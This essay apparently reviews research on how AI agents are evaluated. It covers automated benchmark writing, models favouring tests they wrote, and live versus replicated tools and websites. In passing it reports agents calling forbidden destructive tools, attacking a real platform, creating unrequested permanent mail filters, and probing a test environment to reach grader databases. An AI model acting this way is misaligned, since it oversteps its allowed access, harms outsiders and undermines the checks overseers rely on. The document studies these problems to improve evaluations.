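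The reviewer found problems that the scores didn't show. In the run without human direction, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, although the first failed all five review criteria and the third failed two. The reviewer also found that supposedly neutral evidence files revealed the answers, and that the agent had cited a book chapter but saved only a university's homepage. On Rebuttal Bench, the fifth version had the lowest score up to that point, 47.4, but the reviewer rejected it as infeasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and eventually reached 43.5 with tasks that passed review.

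Li and colleagues also kept two solvers, Nvidia's Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, out of this process. If the agent had only found weaknesses peculiar to the Muse models, the benchmark would have been much easier for other models. The table gives the two solvers' scores on the final versions.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 80 | 98.0 |
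| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed, with sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues used SilentTrain Bench to test the effect of human advice given during the work. After five iterations with detailed direction, Muse Spark still scored above 92. They then split the run in two. One copy of the agent continued alone, and the other received three instructions from a person: give solvers a job lasting several hours, use the complete original files instead of shortened ones, and grade a repair by testing how the program behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final version made with this advice and 88.1 on the one made without it. Nemotron scored 48.8 with the advice and 83.8 without it.

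Li and colleagues conclude that benchmark creation still requires human involvement, and that the involvement has to be specific to be of much help.

### How strong is the evidence that people are needed?

The gap between 98.0 for the benchmark made without human direction and 65.9 for Rebuttal Bench, made with detailed direction, may reflect their different subjects as well as the direction. The agent made only one benchmark without direction, and on a second run it might have chosen a subject that models find much harder. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would need several undirected runs, or an undirected agent that had to work on the same subject as Rebuttal Bench.

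Comparing one-sentence with detailed direction on the same benchmark avoids this problem. However, the detailed direction came with selected sources, so we can't tell whether the instructions or the sources made the difference. This matters because a search agent might be able to collect good sources even if only a person could write the detailed instructions. A run with the sources and a one-sentence instruction would have helped separate the two effects.

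The small number of tasks is another weakness. Each of the ten tasks is worth ten points, so the difference of 6.3 points for Opus 5 on Graveyard Bench is less than one task. If tasks could only be passed or failed, a score of about 84 would have a standard deviation of:

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points

The graders could give partial credit, which makes the real figure smaller, but 6.3 points could still easily be due to chance. Nemotron's 42-point drop on Rebuttal Bench is much harder to explain by chance.

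The split run is the best evidence in the study because both copies had the same agent, subject, sources and first five versions. But it is only one split, and the advice to use longer jobs was practically a request for harder tasks. The three instructions were also quite general, so someone could add them to the standing rules for every future benchmark, and the agent might then do as well without a person watching. In that case, the experiment would have shown that the agent lacked some useful advice, which is a smaller problem than needing a person for every benchmark.

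Muse Spark was also the creator, a solver, the grader of answers and the reviewer. If it misjudges what makes a test valid, it can write a bad test and then approve it. Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to compare research paper sections written by human experts with versions written by models. The two judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When a model scored the sections against a list of criteria that GPT-5.6 had helped to produce, the model-written version won every time. Judging a benchmark is a different task, but in some kinds of work a model's approval is a poor substitute for an expert's.

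Finally, Li and colleagues count a lower score as a better result, as long as the benchmark passes review. Their experiment therefore measures how much people help make valid tests difficult. It offers very little evidence about whether people choose more important subjects, because people chose all three subjects and nobody compared the importance of those subjects with that of the agent's own choice.

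### Writing an evaluation for one particular agent

A company that already has an agent may need a test for that agent more than a benchmark for comparing models. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Zhou, Woo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services investigated whether a coding assistant can write such a test. Their benchmark, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 agents for jobs such as searching for hotels and processing medical documents. For each one, the assistant received the agent's code, records of its work, and either a general request for an evaluation or a specific requirement, such as checking whether the agent extracts the right medical terms.

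The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run on the first attempt and produce a meaningful result. Evaluations that always give a score of zero or run on invented data don't count. When the assistant, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned an evaluation and then wrote the program, it succeeded in only 30% of cases.

Many of the evaluations also measured the wrong things. They averaged 12 metrics each, and the assistant tended to measure things like response time instead of whether the agent had done its job. For an agent that plans trips, the assistant wrote a grader that looked for 30 action verbs, so an itinerary saying a museum was closed could score as well as a detailed plan for visiting it. In another case, the assistant's plan called for experts to rate the work from one to five, but its program only searched for keywords.

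Zhou and colleagues then gave the assistant "evaluation skills", which are instructions for designing an evaluation, reusable code, and access to current software documentation. This raised Eval@1 to 65%. In blind comparisons, three experts preferred the evaluations the assistant made with these skills to those it made without them 79.5% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the assistant lacked human knowledge about evaluation. The assistant often failed because it used outdated names or commands, which has little to do with judgement about what to measure. When Zhou and colleagues removed only the current documentation, Eval@1 fell from 65% to 20%, below the unaided assistant's 30%. One wrong setting accounted for nine of the 14 failures in the 65% run, and the researchers estimate that correcting it would raise Eval@1 to 87.5%. Newer models may also avoid many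 of these mistakes.

The keyword graders are more worrying because a program can run perfectly and still measure nothing useful. The advice does seem to have helped here. In the evaluations written from a general request, the unaided assistant used keyword checks for 15 of the 20 agents, and for five of those it relied on keywords alone. With the skills, it used keywords for four agents and always combined them with a language model's judgement.

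The study also provides some evidence that models can recognise a relevant test. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the same pairs of evaluations as the experts and agreed with the majority about the overall winner in 39 of 40 cases. But one side usually won, so a judge that always chose that side would also have agreed most of the time. The results for the separate criteria are more informative. Opus agreed with the experts in 97.5% of cases about which metrics were more relevant, but in only 60% about which program followed its plan more closely and 50% about which plan was better.

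The model did best on relevance, which is a little surprising because relevance seems to require the most judgement. However, the choice was often between a few focused metrics and a dozen scattered ones. Choosing between two focused evaluations that measure different things would be harder, and the experts might disagree on which is better.

### Do models favour tests they wrote?

If a model writes a test and then takes it, its score may be too high. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated all three sets into English, and ranked the translations. The researchers defined a model's self-bias as follows:

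self-bias = the model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative bias means that a model ranks itself more favourably than the others do, because first place is rank 1. The three biases were between −0.09 and −0.24 when a separate scoring program ranked the translations, and between −0.26 and −0.55 when the model that wrote the test also did the ranking. So writing the test and grading it both contributed to the bias. On average, each model ranked itself first.

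Xu and colleagues think this self-bias arises partly because each model has its own style of writing, and text in that style is easier for it to translate. They had asked for varied texts, but over a fifth of Gemini's contained a lot of repetition. The self-bias was stronger in languages the models were weaker in, so it may be smaller for an English benchmark. They also found self-bias in open-ended chat tasks.

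In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a more basic cause in tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test. This ratio was higher on tests the model had written itself than on human-made tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on a human-made mathematics test would therefore appear about 10% better than average on one it had written.

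Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys. To measure their effect, Yuan and colleagues kept human-written questions and had each model write the answer key. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so it gets credit for wrong answers that match its key. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The rest came from the choice of questions and the writing style.

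The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose a model writes refund requests and believes the 30 days begin when the customer places the order, but the policy counts from delivery. It will mark some valid requests as invalid. If the same model is then tested as the refund agent, it will refuse those requests and pass, while a model that understands the policy will fail.

But self-preference isn't inevitable. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), models from four families wrote tests in which the task was to find the part of a text that doesn't belong. On average, the families did about as well on their own tests as on each other's, and none came first on a test it had written.

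AutoSciBench even shows the opposite effect, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scoring lower than the other on the tasks it wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol led by 77.5% to 62.3% on Opus 4.8's tasks, and Opus 4.8 led by 82.3% to 78.9% on GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is probably because the system kept revising tasks until their author failed them. The system also computed the answers with code, which makes a solver's mistake less likely to match the answer key, although the author can still choose the wrong calculation.

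So the direction of the bias depends on how the system writes and selects tasks. If someone used one half of AutoSciBench to choose between these two models, the result would depend on which model wrote that half. Yuan and colleagues recommend having several models write tests, rewrite one another's questions and compare answers, and giving less weight to models whose tests disagree with the rest. This raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but it doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. These studies of self-preference also mostly used questions and translations, so the bias could be different for agents that use tools.

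### Can a model write a test that is too hard for it?

Whoever writes a task has to know the right answer to write a reliable grader. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) point out in *A Decade in a Day* that this limits how difficult a model can make the tasks it writes. An agent wrote 153 of their 255 tasks, which are for agents that use desktop programs such as the 3D modelling software Blender. It had to produce a correct finished file for each task it wrote, so without help it would tend to write tasks that similar agents could already solve.

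Wu and colleagues got around this by giving the author advantages that the solver doesn't have. The author received instructions for the particular software where available, and could build the correct file with a separate programming library, while the solver had to use the program itself.

A model that writes a task can also know the answer because it created the problem. Adding errors to a set of genetic barcodes is much easier than noticing them in someone else's data. SilentTrain Bench instead uses faults from the histories of real software projects, where programmers have already recorded the repair. In both cases, a model can write a task that it would fail to solve.

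This method only works for problems whose answers someone can plant or look up. It suits a hidden fault in a program, but not the question of whether the kitchenware shop should extend its refund period to 60 days, because nobody knows the right answer to that yet.

The results from AutoSciBench suggest that the ability of the model writing the tasks matters, but doesn't set a fixed limit on their difficulty. Opus 4.8 failed more than a third of its own tasks, and its successor failed fewer than a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol generally solved more tasks than Opus 4.8 but wrote easier ones. The best solver isn't necessarily the best task writer, so a designer should try several models.

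### Difficulty and importance

AI systems can already do most of the technical checking. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop programs, along with the starting files and the code that checks the results. Their system rejects tasks that are too short, need files it can't create, or have results it can't inspect. To find faults in its checkers, it runs an agent on about 15 easier tasks per program and compares the checkers' verdicts with a language model's. On the finished tasks, the coded checkers agreed with human judges more closely than a language model did.

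The people who designed these systems decided what to check, and human inspection still finds faults. But a system can test whether an evaluation runs, whether a task has a solution, and whether a grader accepts that solution. When the system makes a mistake, another test can reveal it.

It is much harder to check whether an ability is worth measuring. OpenComputer has a model propose realistic goals for a user, and AutoSciBench and AutoBenchmark have models rate usefulness. In each case, a model makes the judgement. To check that judgement, someone would have to see whether the evaluation's results helped people make better decisions.

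An evaluation can be difficult without being useful. Suppose the shop's owner asks a system to generate refund requests that the best models fail to handle. It might write messages in which customers give the delivery date as a riddle. Even if every riddle had one correct solution and the benchmark passed every technical check, the owner would learn nothing useful, because customers don't write like that.

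An easy test can also be important. Perhaps all the best models correctly refer a $101 refund request to a manager. AutoBenchmark favours tests that produce low scores, so it would tend to replace such requests with harder ones. The owner should keep them, because a new version of the agent that fails even a few isn't ready to use the payment tool unsupervised. A score of 98% on these requests might therefore change the owner's decision, even though 40% on the riddles wouldn't.

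Li and colleagues have a good reason to want difficult benchmarks. Researchers use benchmarks to compare the newest models and find out what they still can't do, and a test on which every model scores 98 is useless for that. But difficulty is valuable only when the subject is already worth studying.

AI systems may eventually be able to judge importance too. Li and colleagues expect their results to change as models become more powerful, and offer AutoBenchmark as a way to track this. Much of the evidence that people use to choose a subject is also available to a model. OpenAI, for example, relied mostly on labour statistics to choose the occupations in GDPval. A model with access to the shop's accounts could work out which refund mistakes had cost the most and write tests for those. It might do this better than an owner who remembers only the most recent complaint. Human judgement is also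 imperfect, since benchmarks designed by people have concentrated on software and neglected most other work.

The strongest argument against full delegation is that importance partly depends on what someone wants. One owner might accept a few wrong refunds to keep customers happy, while another can't afford to lose the money. They need different tests, and a model can't learn from labour statistics which owner it is working for. It could ask, and a few answers might be enough for it to design the rest of the test. Choosing which problems are meaningful for AI research as a whole is harder because there is no single owner to ask. Li and colleagues call this "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

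Researchers could test how much of this judgement a model can take over by asking experienced people and AI systems to design evaluations for the same refund agent, with the same information about the shop. The owner would use each evaluation to decide which refunds the agent may handle alone, and the researchers would then count the costly mistakes and the refunds sent to a manager unnecessarily. If decisions based on the AI systems' evaluations were at least as good as those based on people's evaluations across many different businesses, there would be little reason to keep a person in charge of designing evaluations.

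## What is gained and lost with live tools?

The most direct way to handle an agent's tool calls is to send them to the real service. Its responses are authentic, its behavior can change over time, and the agent's calls can have real effects.

### Problems that a copy may leave out

Suppose the kitchenware shop's refund agent requests all of a customer's orders from the order database. A simple simulated copy returns the whole list. The real database might return only the first 20, with a code for requesting the next 20, and an agent that ignores the code could miss the order with the kettle. The database might also reject the agent's fifth request within one second, or reject a date because last week's update changed the format. A designer could build any of these problems into the copy, but would have to think of the problem first.

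*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses only servers that people run in practice. It has 1,000 tasks and 36 MCP servers, which offer 220 tools for uses such as web search, maps, financial data and team chat. The calls reach live services, so the agent has to deal with rate limits, results split into pages, software version mismatches, and errors that disappear on the next attempt.

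In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on controls for online advertisements, and wants to know when and where the company's most engaging advertising campaign ran. The agent has to find the paper with a search tool for scientific articles, then find and search the right database in Notion, an online workspace. The request names neither service, and most of the available tools are irrelevant. Three campaigns are tied, so a complete answer includes all three. A language model compares the answer with a list of facts, and the agent passes if it earns at least 75% of the possible credit.

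The benchmark offers some evidence that tool errors matter. A language model diagnosed about 6,900 failures by 20 models and named one main cause for each. In 10.3% of them, the cause was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error. This share ranged from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18.8% for GLM-4.7, and a test whose tools never returned errors would miss that difference. However, the diagnosis doesn't separate errors that came from the live service from those the agent caused with a bad call, which an accurate copy would also return. In most failures (63.3%), the agent misunderstood the task, stopped too early or misused the results, which can happen with any kind of tool. Bandi and colleagues didn't run the same tasks on copies, so we can't tell how much the live services changed the scores.

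Designers who use live services still control much of the evaluation. An MCP server is often a small program that passes the agent's calls to a service elsewhere. Bandi and colleagues run a fixed version of each server in a container (an isolated software environment) and restart it between tasks so that nothing carries over. The containers can connect only to approved addresses. The designers also choose the tools for each task, limit the agent to 100 calls, and write the list of facts.

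The designers told the task writers to use only information that would stay valid throughout the evaluation. This makes grading possible but excludes many of the questions people need a live tool to answer, such as whether a train is late or what a share costs now. The designers also can't control the services. Their published results reflect how the services behaved in May 2026, and they expect a few tasks to become impossible or trivially easy over time.

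### How much do the responses change?

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measures drift directly and presents a benchmark designed around it, with tasks that come from successful runs on live servers.

First, a language model reads descriptions of the tools on some servers and writes goals a user might have. An agent then pursues each goal on the live servers. If it succeeds, another model reads the record of the run and lists the effects any correct solution should produce. In one example, a user wants to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The agent looked up general information about the companies' shares, their quarterly earnings, a year of share prices, and two kinds of financial statement. Each lookup became a checkpoint, and either of two tools can satisfy the price checkpoint. A task can also list forbidden effects, such as changing the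 wrong record, and an agent that causes one fails the task.

The program then grades the original run against the new checkpoints and rejects the task if that run fails. Kamiński and colleagues also checked 100 tasks by hand and judged 95 valid as written. They knew they were checking their own system, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

Grading by effects works with live data. A reference answer that contains today's share price will be wrong tomorrow, but the requirement to look up a year of prices stays valid. The drawback is that an agent could collect all the right figures, name the wrong company as the most profitable, and still pass. In the example, the grader also checks the agent's last message for a few words, including "Apple" and "earnings", but this check wouldn't catch a wrong comparison. MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, so it can catch that mistake,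 but it needs facts that don't change.

To measure drift, Kamiński and colleagues resent the calls from 246 recorded runs to the live servers, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, on 113 servers, 33% returned the recorded response and 67% returned something different. Four calls (0.4%) had broken because an interface had changed or data had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons, possibly including network faults. If all of those were permanently broken, the broken share would be 26%.

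Silent changes in a tool's responses are more troublesome for a designer than broken tools. A broken tool returns an error, which someone will probably notice in the transcript, but a changed response looks like an ordinary success, so a grader with an old reference answer marks the agent wrong.

Drift also varied a lot by subject:

| Kind of server | Completed calls | Identical responses |
|---|---|---|
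| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

Developer tools often serve numbered versions of software or documentation, which rarely change. Scholarly and government sources often return ranked search results, and the ranking can change whenever someone adds a document. The 90% is a rough estimate because it is based on 29 calls. The overall figure of 33% depends heavily on legal sources, which supplied 46% of the calls.

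Small amounts of drift add up over a long task. Suppose a recorded run has five calls and each has an independent chance of returning the same response:

at 90% per call: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

at 22% per call: 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%

So well over half of the runs with developer tools would replay identically, compared with about one in 2,000 for the scholarly and government sources. But calls in a run often go to the same server, so they aren't independent. Some legal servers always returned the same responses, and others almost never did. If each run used one server, and a quarter of the servers always returned the same responses while the rest never did, about a quarter of the five-call runs would replay identically. Multiplying the averages would suggest only 0.1%.

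A tool's response can also change without changing the right answer. A search tool might return the same ten articles in a new order, and the agent could still find the one it needs. The test compares responses, so it doesn't show how many tasks would have needed a new reference answer. It also can't show how quickly recordings go out of date, because the researchers repeated each run only once.

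### Why a benchmark built on live servers uses replay

On live servers, an agent's score would depend partly on the day of the test and on the subjects of its tasks, so Kamiński and colleagues use replay for their leaderboard. An agent whose call is close enough to a recorded one gets the recorded response, so every agent faces the same data. Scored by pass^3, the 24 models in the study solved between 7% and 51% of the 750 tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. On average, models solved 39% of the tasks that required one or two tools in sequence, but only 13% of those that required five or more.

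Replay works badly when an agent approaches the task differently from the recorded agent. Suppose the recorded agent looked up the cracked kettle by order number. A second agent searches by the customer's email address instead, which the shop's real database allows. Nobody recorded that search, so the agent gets an error. It may then try the order number and recover. But if it concludes that the database is down and refers the customer to a manager, it fails a task it would have completed with the live tool.

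Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that replay counts an entirely new route as a failure. Their framework can also run agents live, which removes this restriction, but the leaderboard doesn't use that mode. Agents can still make extra calls and can usually do the steps in any order, and 15.5% of the checkpoints that require a tool accept at least two different tools.

The human review suggests that the grading is still much too strict. Annotators checked the results of the strongest model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and made 975 judgements in total:

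| | Annotator passed it | Annotator failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed it | 488 | 26 |
| Grader failed it | 230 | 231 |

The annotator agreed with about 95% of the grader's passes, but thought the agent had succeeded in half of the attempts the grader failed. A pass is therefore good evidence of success, while a fail is very weak evidence that the agent failed, so the researchers describe their scores as lower bounds.

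The review doesn't show how many of the 230 wrongly failed attempts involved a call that nobody had recorded. Some may instead have failed because the agent used an equivalent tool that wasn't on the list or needed a file that was missing during the test. Separately, 104 tasks written before the automatic check was in force had recordings that didn't produce all the required effects. Leaving out these tasks raised every model's score by about six percentage points but didn't change the ranking. A grader that is equally strict with every agent could still rank them correctly, but an agent that often finds unusual solutions would lose more points than one that works like the recorded agents. The annotators reviewed only one model, so we don't know how large this effect is.

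### A fixed version can still change

Designers often fix the version of an MCP server to keep it from changing, as Bandi and colleagues did. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *ProbeID* by sending the same requests to 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Although the versions stayed fixed, 7 of the 59 tools stopped giving their recorded responses. Three of the seven changed after someone reinstalled the same version. Their method ignores details that are expected to vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, so those don't explain the changes.

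The version number identifies only the program the designer installed. If the shop's payment company changes its refund rules, the MCP server on the shop's computer stays the same but its responses change. Reinstalling a program can also bring in newer versions of other software it relies on.

The seven tools are about 12% of the total, well below the 67% of calls that drifted for Kamiński and colleagues, but the figures measure different things because Chen and colleagues counted tools instead of calls. Most of Chen and colleagues' tools always gave the same response to the same request. Both results suggest that a designer should send a few known requests before each evaluation and check whether the responses have changed, even if nobody has updated anything.

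### Real tools aren't necessarily typical

Designers who use live tools naturally choose ones that work. Bandi and colleagues looked for stable, well-documented servers. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) investigated what such choices leave out.

In August 2026 the protocol's official registry listed 24,135 servers. Afsar randomly selected 400 of the 7,258 active ones that users install from npm, a public collection of JavaScript software, and run on their own computers. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. In total, 195 (48.8%) started, 150 (37.5%) failed during the first exchange of messages, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, and two were no longer available.

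In an earlier set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 had started (66.7%). Afsar attributes the difference of about 18 points to choosing servers by hand. That effect is probably real, but 24 servers are too few to measure it well, and chance could explain much of the difference. Some of the 150 failures may also have been temporary. The draw excluded servers that run only remotely, which by then made up half of the registry and may be even less stable. Afsar cites a security audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of the servers reachable over the internet had disappeared within three days.

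Most evaluations are right to leave out servers that don't work. The shop wouldn't give its refund agent a payment tool that doesn't start, so testing the agent with one would reveal little about its work. But if an agent has to choose its own tools from the registry, a test with only working servers leaves out a large part of its job.

A test that uses real servers can still be easier than real use if its designer chooses the tools in advance, because finding the right tools can be difficult even when they all work. On the DynamicMCPBench leaderboard, each agent gets the tools it needs plus eight others. On 150 of the tasks, four models instead had to rely on a search program that picked eight tools from the full catalogue of 1,168. Their success rates fell by 16 to 23 percentage points, mostly because the search program often left out a tool they needed.

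Afsar also compared two tool-use benchmarks with the 2,766 deployed tools on the servers that started. Of the deployed tools, 0.4% were exact repeats, with the same name and description as another, compared with 68.8% of the tool records in BFCL v4 and 85.6% of those in UltraTool. A benchmark can use one tool in many tasks, so the repeats aren't necessarily a fault, but counting the records would greatly overestimate the number of different tools.

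After removing the exact repeats, Afsar looked for descriptions with very similar wording. Of the deployed tools, 2.8% closely resembled another, always one on the same server, such as a pair of tools for listing and creating the same kind of record. The share was 16.7% in BFCL v4, where nearly all the similar tools belonged to different tasks, and 0.3% in UltraTool. So BFCL v4 is less varied than it looks, but UltraTool shows that invented tools don't have to be repetitive. The comparison covers only the wording of the descriptions, not whether the invented tools respond like real ones.

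### The live web

Websites cause additional problems because their owners design them for people and often try to keep programs out. Tasks on live websites can also go out of date. The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) examined every task and found more than 75 with fixed dates, many of which have passed. One task is to find a hotel in Bali for the first days of January 2024, which booking sites can no longer offer.

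Researchers usually move such dates into the future, but in different ways. Akkil and colleagues cite a study that added eight months. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) added three years to the dates in 64 tasks. In Akkil and colleagues' own version of the Bali task, the stay always begins 20 days after the test. The choice affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Reaching a date 20 days away takes at most one click, while reaching one ten months away could take ten.

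Other tasks depend on the time or place of the test. One asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now, so the right answer is different at night. The sports website ESPN may leave ice hockey off its homepage in some countries, and visitors from the European Union often have to deal with a cookie notice first. Many published studies don't report where their agents ran.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks to leave out. Pham-Dinh and colleagues reduced WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536. They removed 48 that earlier researchers had treated as impossible and 16 with outdated wording. The other 43 they removed were on the Cambridge Dictionary website, where a check by the security company Cloudflare stopped their browser on nearly every visit. They also removed nine sites from Online-Mind2Web because of similar checks, reducing it from 300 tasks to 280.

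The researchers tested one agent on both the full and reduced sets. Removing tasks from WebVoyager raised its score by almost nine points, from 60.3% (388 of 643 tasks) to 69.2% (371 of 536), though the agent was unchanged. On Online-Mind2Web, where they removed far fewer tasks, its score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

Leaving out a site that no agent can open is reasonable. Pham-Dinh and colleagues fixed their lists in advance and used them for every agent, so comparisons within their study are fair. But another laboratory whose network Cloudflare doesn't block would keep the dictionary tasks, and its scores wouldn't be comparable with theirs. The agent also passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so either some of them were possible or the automatic judge made mistakes.

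Differences in procedure may explain some large gaps between published scores. Akkil and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.6% for OpenAI's Operator agent on their revised benchmark, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the revision also required the agent to stay on the named website and replaced some easy tasks with harder ones. A model could probably answer about 15% of the original tasks from memory or with a single search.

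Reference answers go out of date too. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent built for a contest on WebRetriever, another live-web benchmark. In 13 of the 100 public tasks, the reference answer was outdated or used a different definition from the website's. Another 16 tasks were on sites that Han's network couldn't reach. Up to 29 tasks could therefore count against an agent for reasons unrelated to its ability. Han suggests saving a dated screenshot with every reference answer. The answer would still go out of date, but a reviewer could see whether the agent had made a mistake or the page had changed.

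A blocked site can also change what the test measures. An early version of Han's agent answered from memory when it reached a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. A grader that checks only the answer might not detect this.

Even a benchmark built from files can depend on the web. Brand and Burnham found that some GDPval tasks rely on web pages or on hindsight. A page may have changed since the expert used it. Hindsight can make a task much easier. For example, if a request written in spring asks for a forecast of summer sales, an agent that attempts it in autumn might be able to look up the real figures.

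### Cost, credentials and privacy

Some of the time and money these tests take has little to do with live tools. The experts who wrote the tasks for MCP-Atlas spent an average of 4.6 hours on each, or about 4,600 hours in total, and good tasks for a replica would also take a lot of work. Han paid about $170 to $230 for each run of 100 tasks, largely because the agent sent its five latest screenshots to the model at every step, as it would on a copy of the website.

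Live tools make testing more expensive and slower because designers have to repeat tests and wait between them. If the data have changed since an earlier agent was tested, a designer can't fairly compare its score with a new agent's, so both agents have to run again. At Han's prices, retesting five agents on 100 tasks would cost about $1,000 each time. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that websites checked for robots more often when many requests came from the same address, so in their Online-Mind2Web tests they ran only one attempt at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next.

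Many live services also require an account. Bandi and colleagues don't publish their passwords and access keys, so anyone who wants to repeat the full test needs accounts of their own. A cheaper account may allow fewer requests, in which case the agent will see more errors than in the original test.

With real accounts, private information can end up in the test's records. If the shop tested its agent on the live mailbox, the transcripts would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The company that runs the model and anyone who graded the results would receive this information. Bandi and colleagues warn about this risk and about breaking services' terms of use, and they publish lists of facts and scores instead of the tools' original responses. The shop could set up a separate mailbox with invented customers, but it would be less varied and untidy than the real one.

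### Harm to outsiders

Live tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. One WebVoyager task tells the agent to book a hotel near the Louvre, although its designers only wanted it to find one. An agent with access to a saved payment card might take the instruction literally and book a room that a real guest wanted. Akkil and colleagues changed "book" to "find" in the task's wording.

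Agents rarely take destructive actions by mistake, but evaluations involve so many attempts that even a low rate matters. In DynamicMCPBench, a forbidden destructive tool was available in 8,496 runs, and agents used it in 75 of them, or 0.9%. These calls had no effect because the responses came from recordings, but on live accounts they would have been real destructive actions. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked a real platform, as METR reported in August.

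Kamiński and colleagues require every server that can change data to run in a sandbox, even while the first agent is exploring. About 12% of their tasks involve changing data, and in the rest the agent only reads live data. To follow the same rule, a designer has to know which tools can change data. MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's random sample had no safety labels. The shop's designer would have to check each tool by hand before leaving it live.

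## How are copies of real tools built and checked?

A replica of the payment tool would let the kitchenware shop's designer test refunds without paying them out, but the results are useful only if the replica responds much like the real service.

### Before and after a refund

*ClawsBench* follows the usual procedure with its five replicas of Google's office services and Slack. Before each task, the test software saves a snapshot of each replica's database. After the task, a grading program checks what the agent changed. Restoring the snapshots lets the next attempt start from the same point.

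Suppose an agent has to handle the cracked kettle in order 4471. The designer can find the required final state by running a correct solution on a fresh copy of the tools and saving the resulting state.

| Record | Before | Required afterwards | After the agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on order 4471 | None | $38 | $38 |
| Status of order 4471 | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded |
| Replies to the customer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
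| Mailbox filters | None | None | Delete any message containing "cracked" |

The agent correctly told the customer that $38 was on its way, so a grader that read only the reply would pass it. But the next customer with a cracked kettle will never get an answer. Similarly, in *ClawsBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 created at least 23 permanent Gmail filters when the task was a one-time cleanup.

Two good replies will differ in wording and arrival time, so the grader should also ignore the time and accept any reply with the right amount.

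A final state doesn't show everything the agent did. If the agent opened another customer's order and changed nothing, the database would look the same. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the agent's messages and the database at every turn. It defines milestones, which must happen, and minefields, which must not. In one task, the agent has to send a text message from a phone whose mobile service is off. It can turn on the service and look up the contact in either order, but must do both before sending. In another task, calculating a time difference is a minefield because the agent can't find out the current time and would have to invent it. Hitting a minefield reduces the score to zero. However, the designer has to think of each forbidden event, while comparing the whole database can reveal a change that nobody expected, such as the new filter.

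Replicas also carry a risk that real services don't, because the data that the grader will inspect is stored close to the agent, which may try to access it directly. All six models in *ClawsBench* probed the test's surroundings, and some tried to open the databases directly, but file permissions blocked every attempt across 7,224 runs.

### Comparing the copy with the original

*ClawsBench* checked its replicas against real services by sending requests to real accounts and recording 169 pairs of requests and responses. It compared the recorded responses with the replicas' responses field by field, and added 328 automated tests to repeat the comparison. It found 11 recurring classes of bug this way and fixed them before testing any agents. It also logged 65 surprising behaviors of the real services.

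Even bugs that sound trivial, as many of these do, can make a task easier. For example, a replica might return a whole record after a change when the real service returns only a few fields. Suppose the shop's real payment tool confirms a refund with just a reference number, but the replica returns the full updated order. An agent using the replica can then see that the order's status is correct without having to look it up. Other bugs are more obviously serious. Some replicas changed the wrong data in response to a request, which could make a grader fail an agent that had done everything right.

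The comparison is incomplete. The replicas implement 189 of the 248 operations in the real interfaces, including only 45 of Slack's 83. Gmail has 33 recordings for 62 implemented operations, so at least 29 have no recording. The automated tests also compare the structure of responses, so they would detect a refund amount stored as text instead of a number but could miss $380 in place of $38.

It is also unclear how much this accuracy affects scores. The designers acknowledge they can't confirm that simpler copies would have produced different results. Running the same agents before and after fixing the bugs would have helped answer this.

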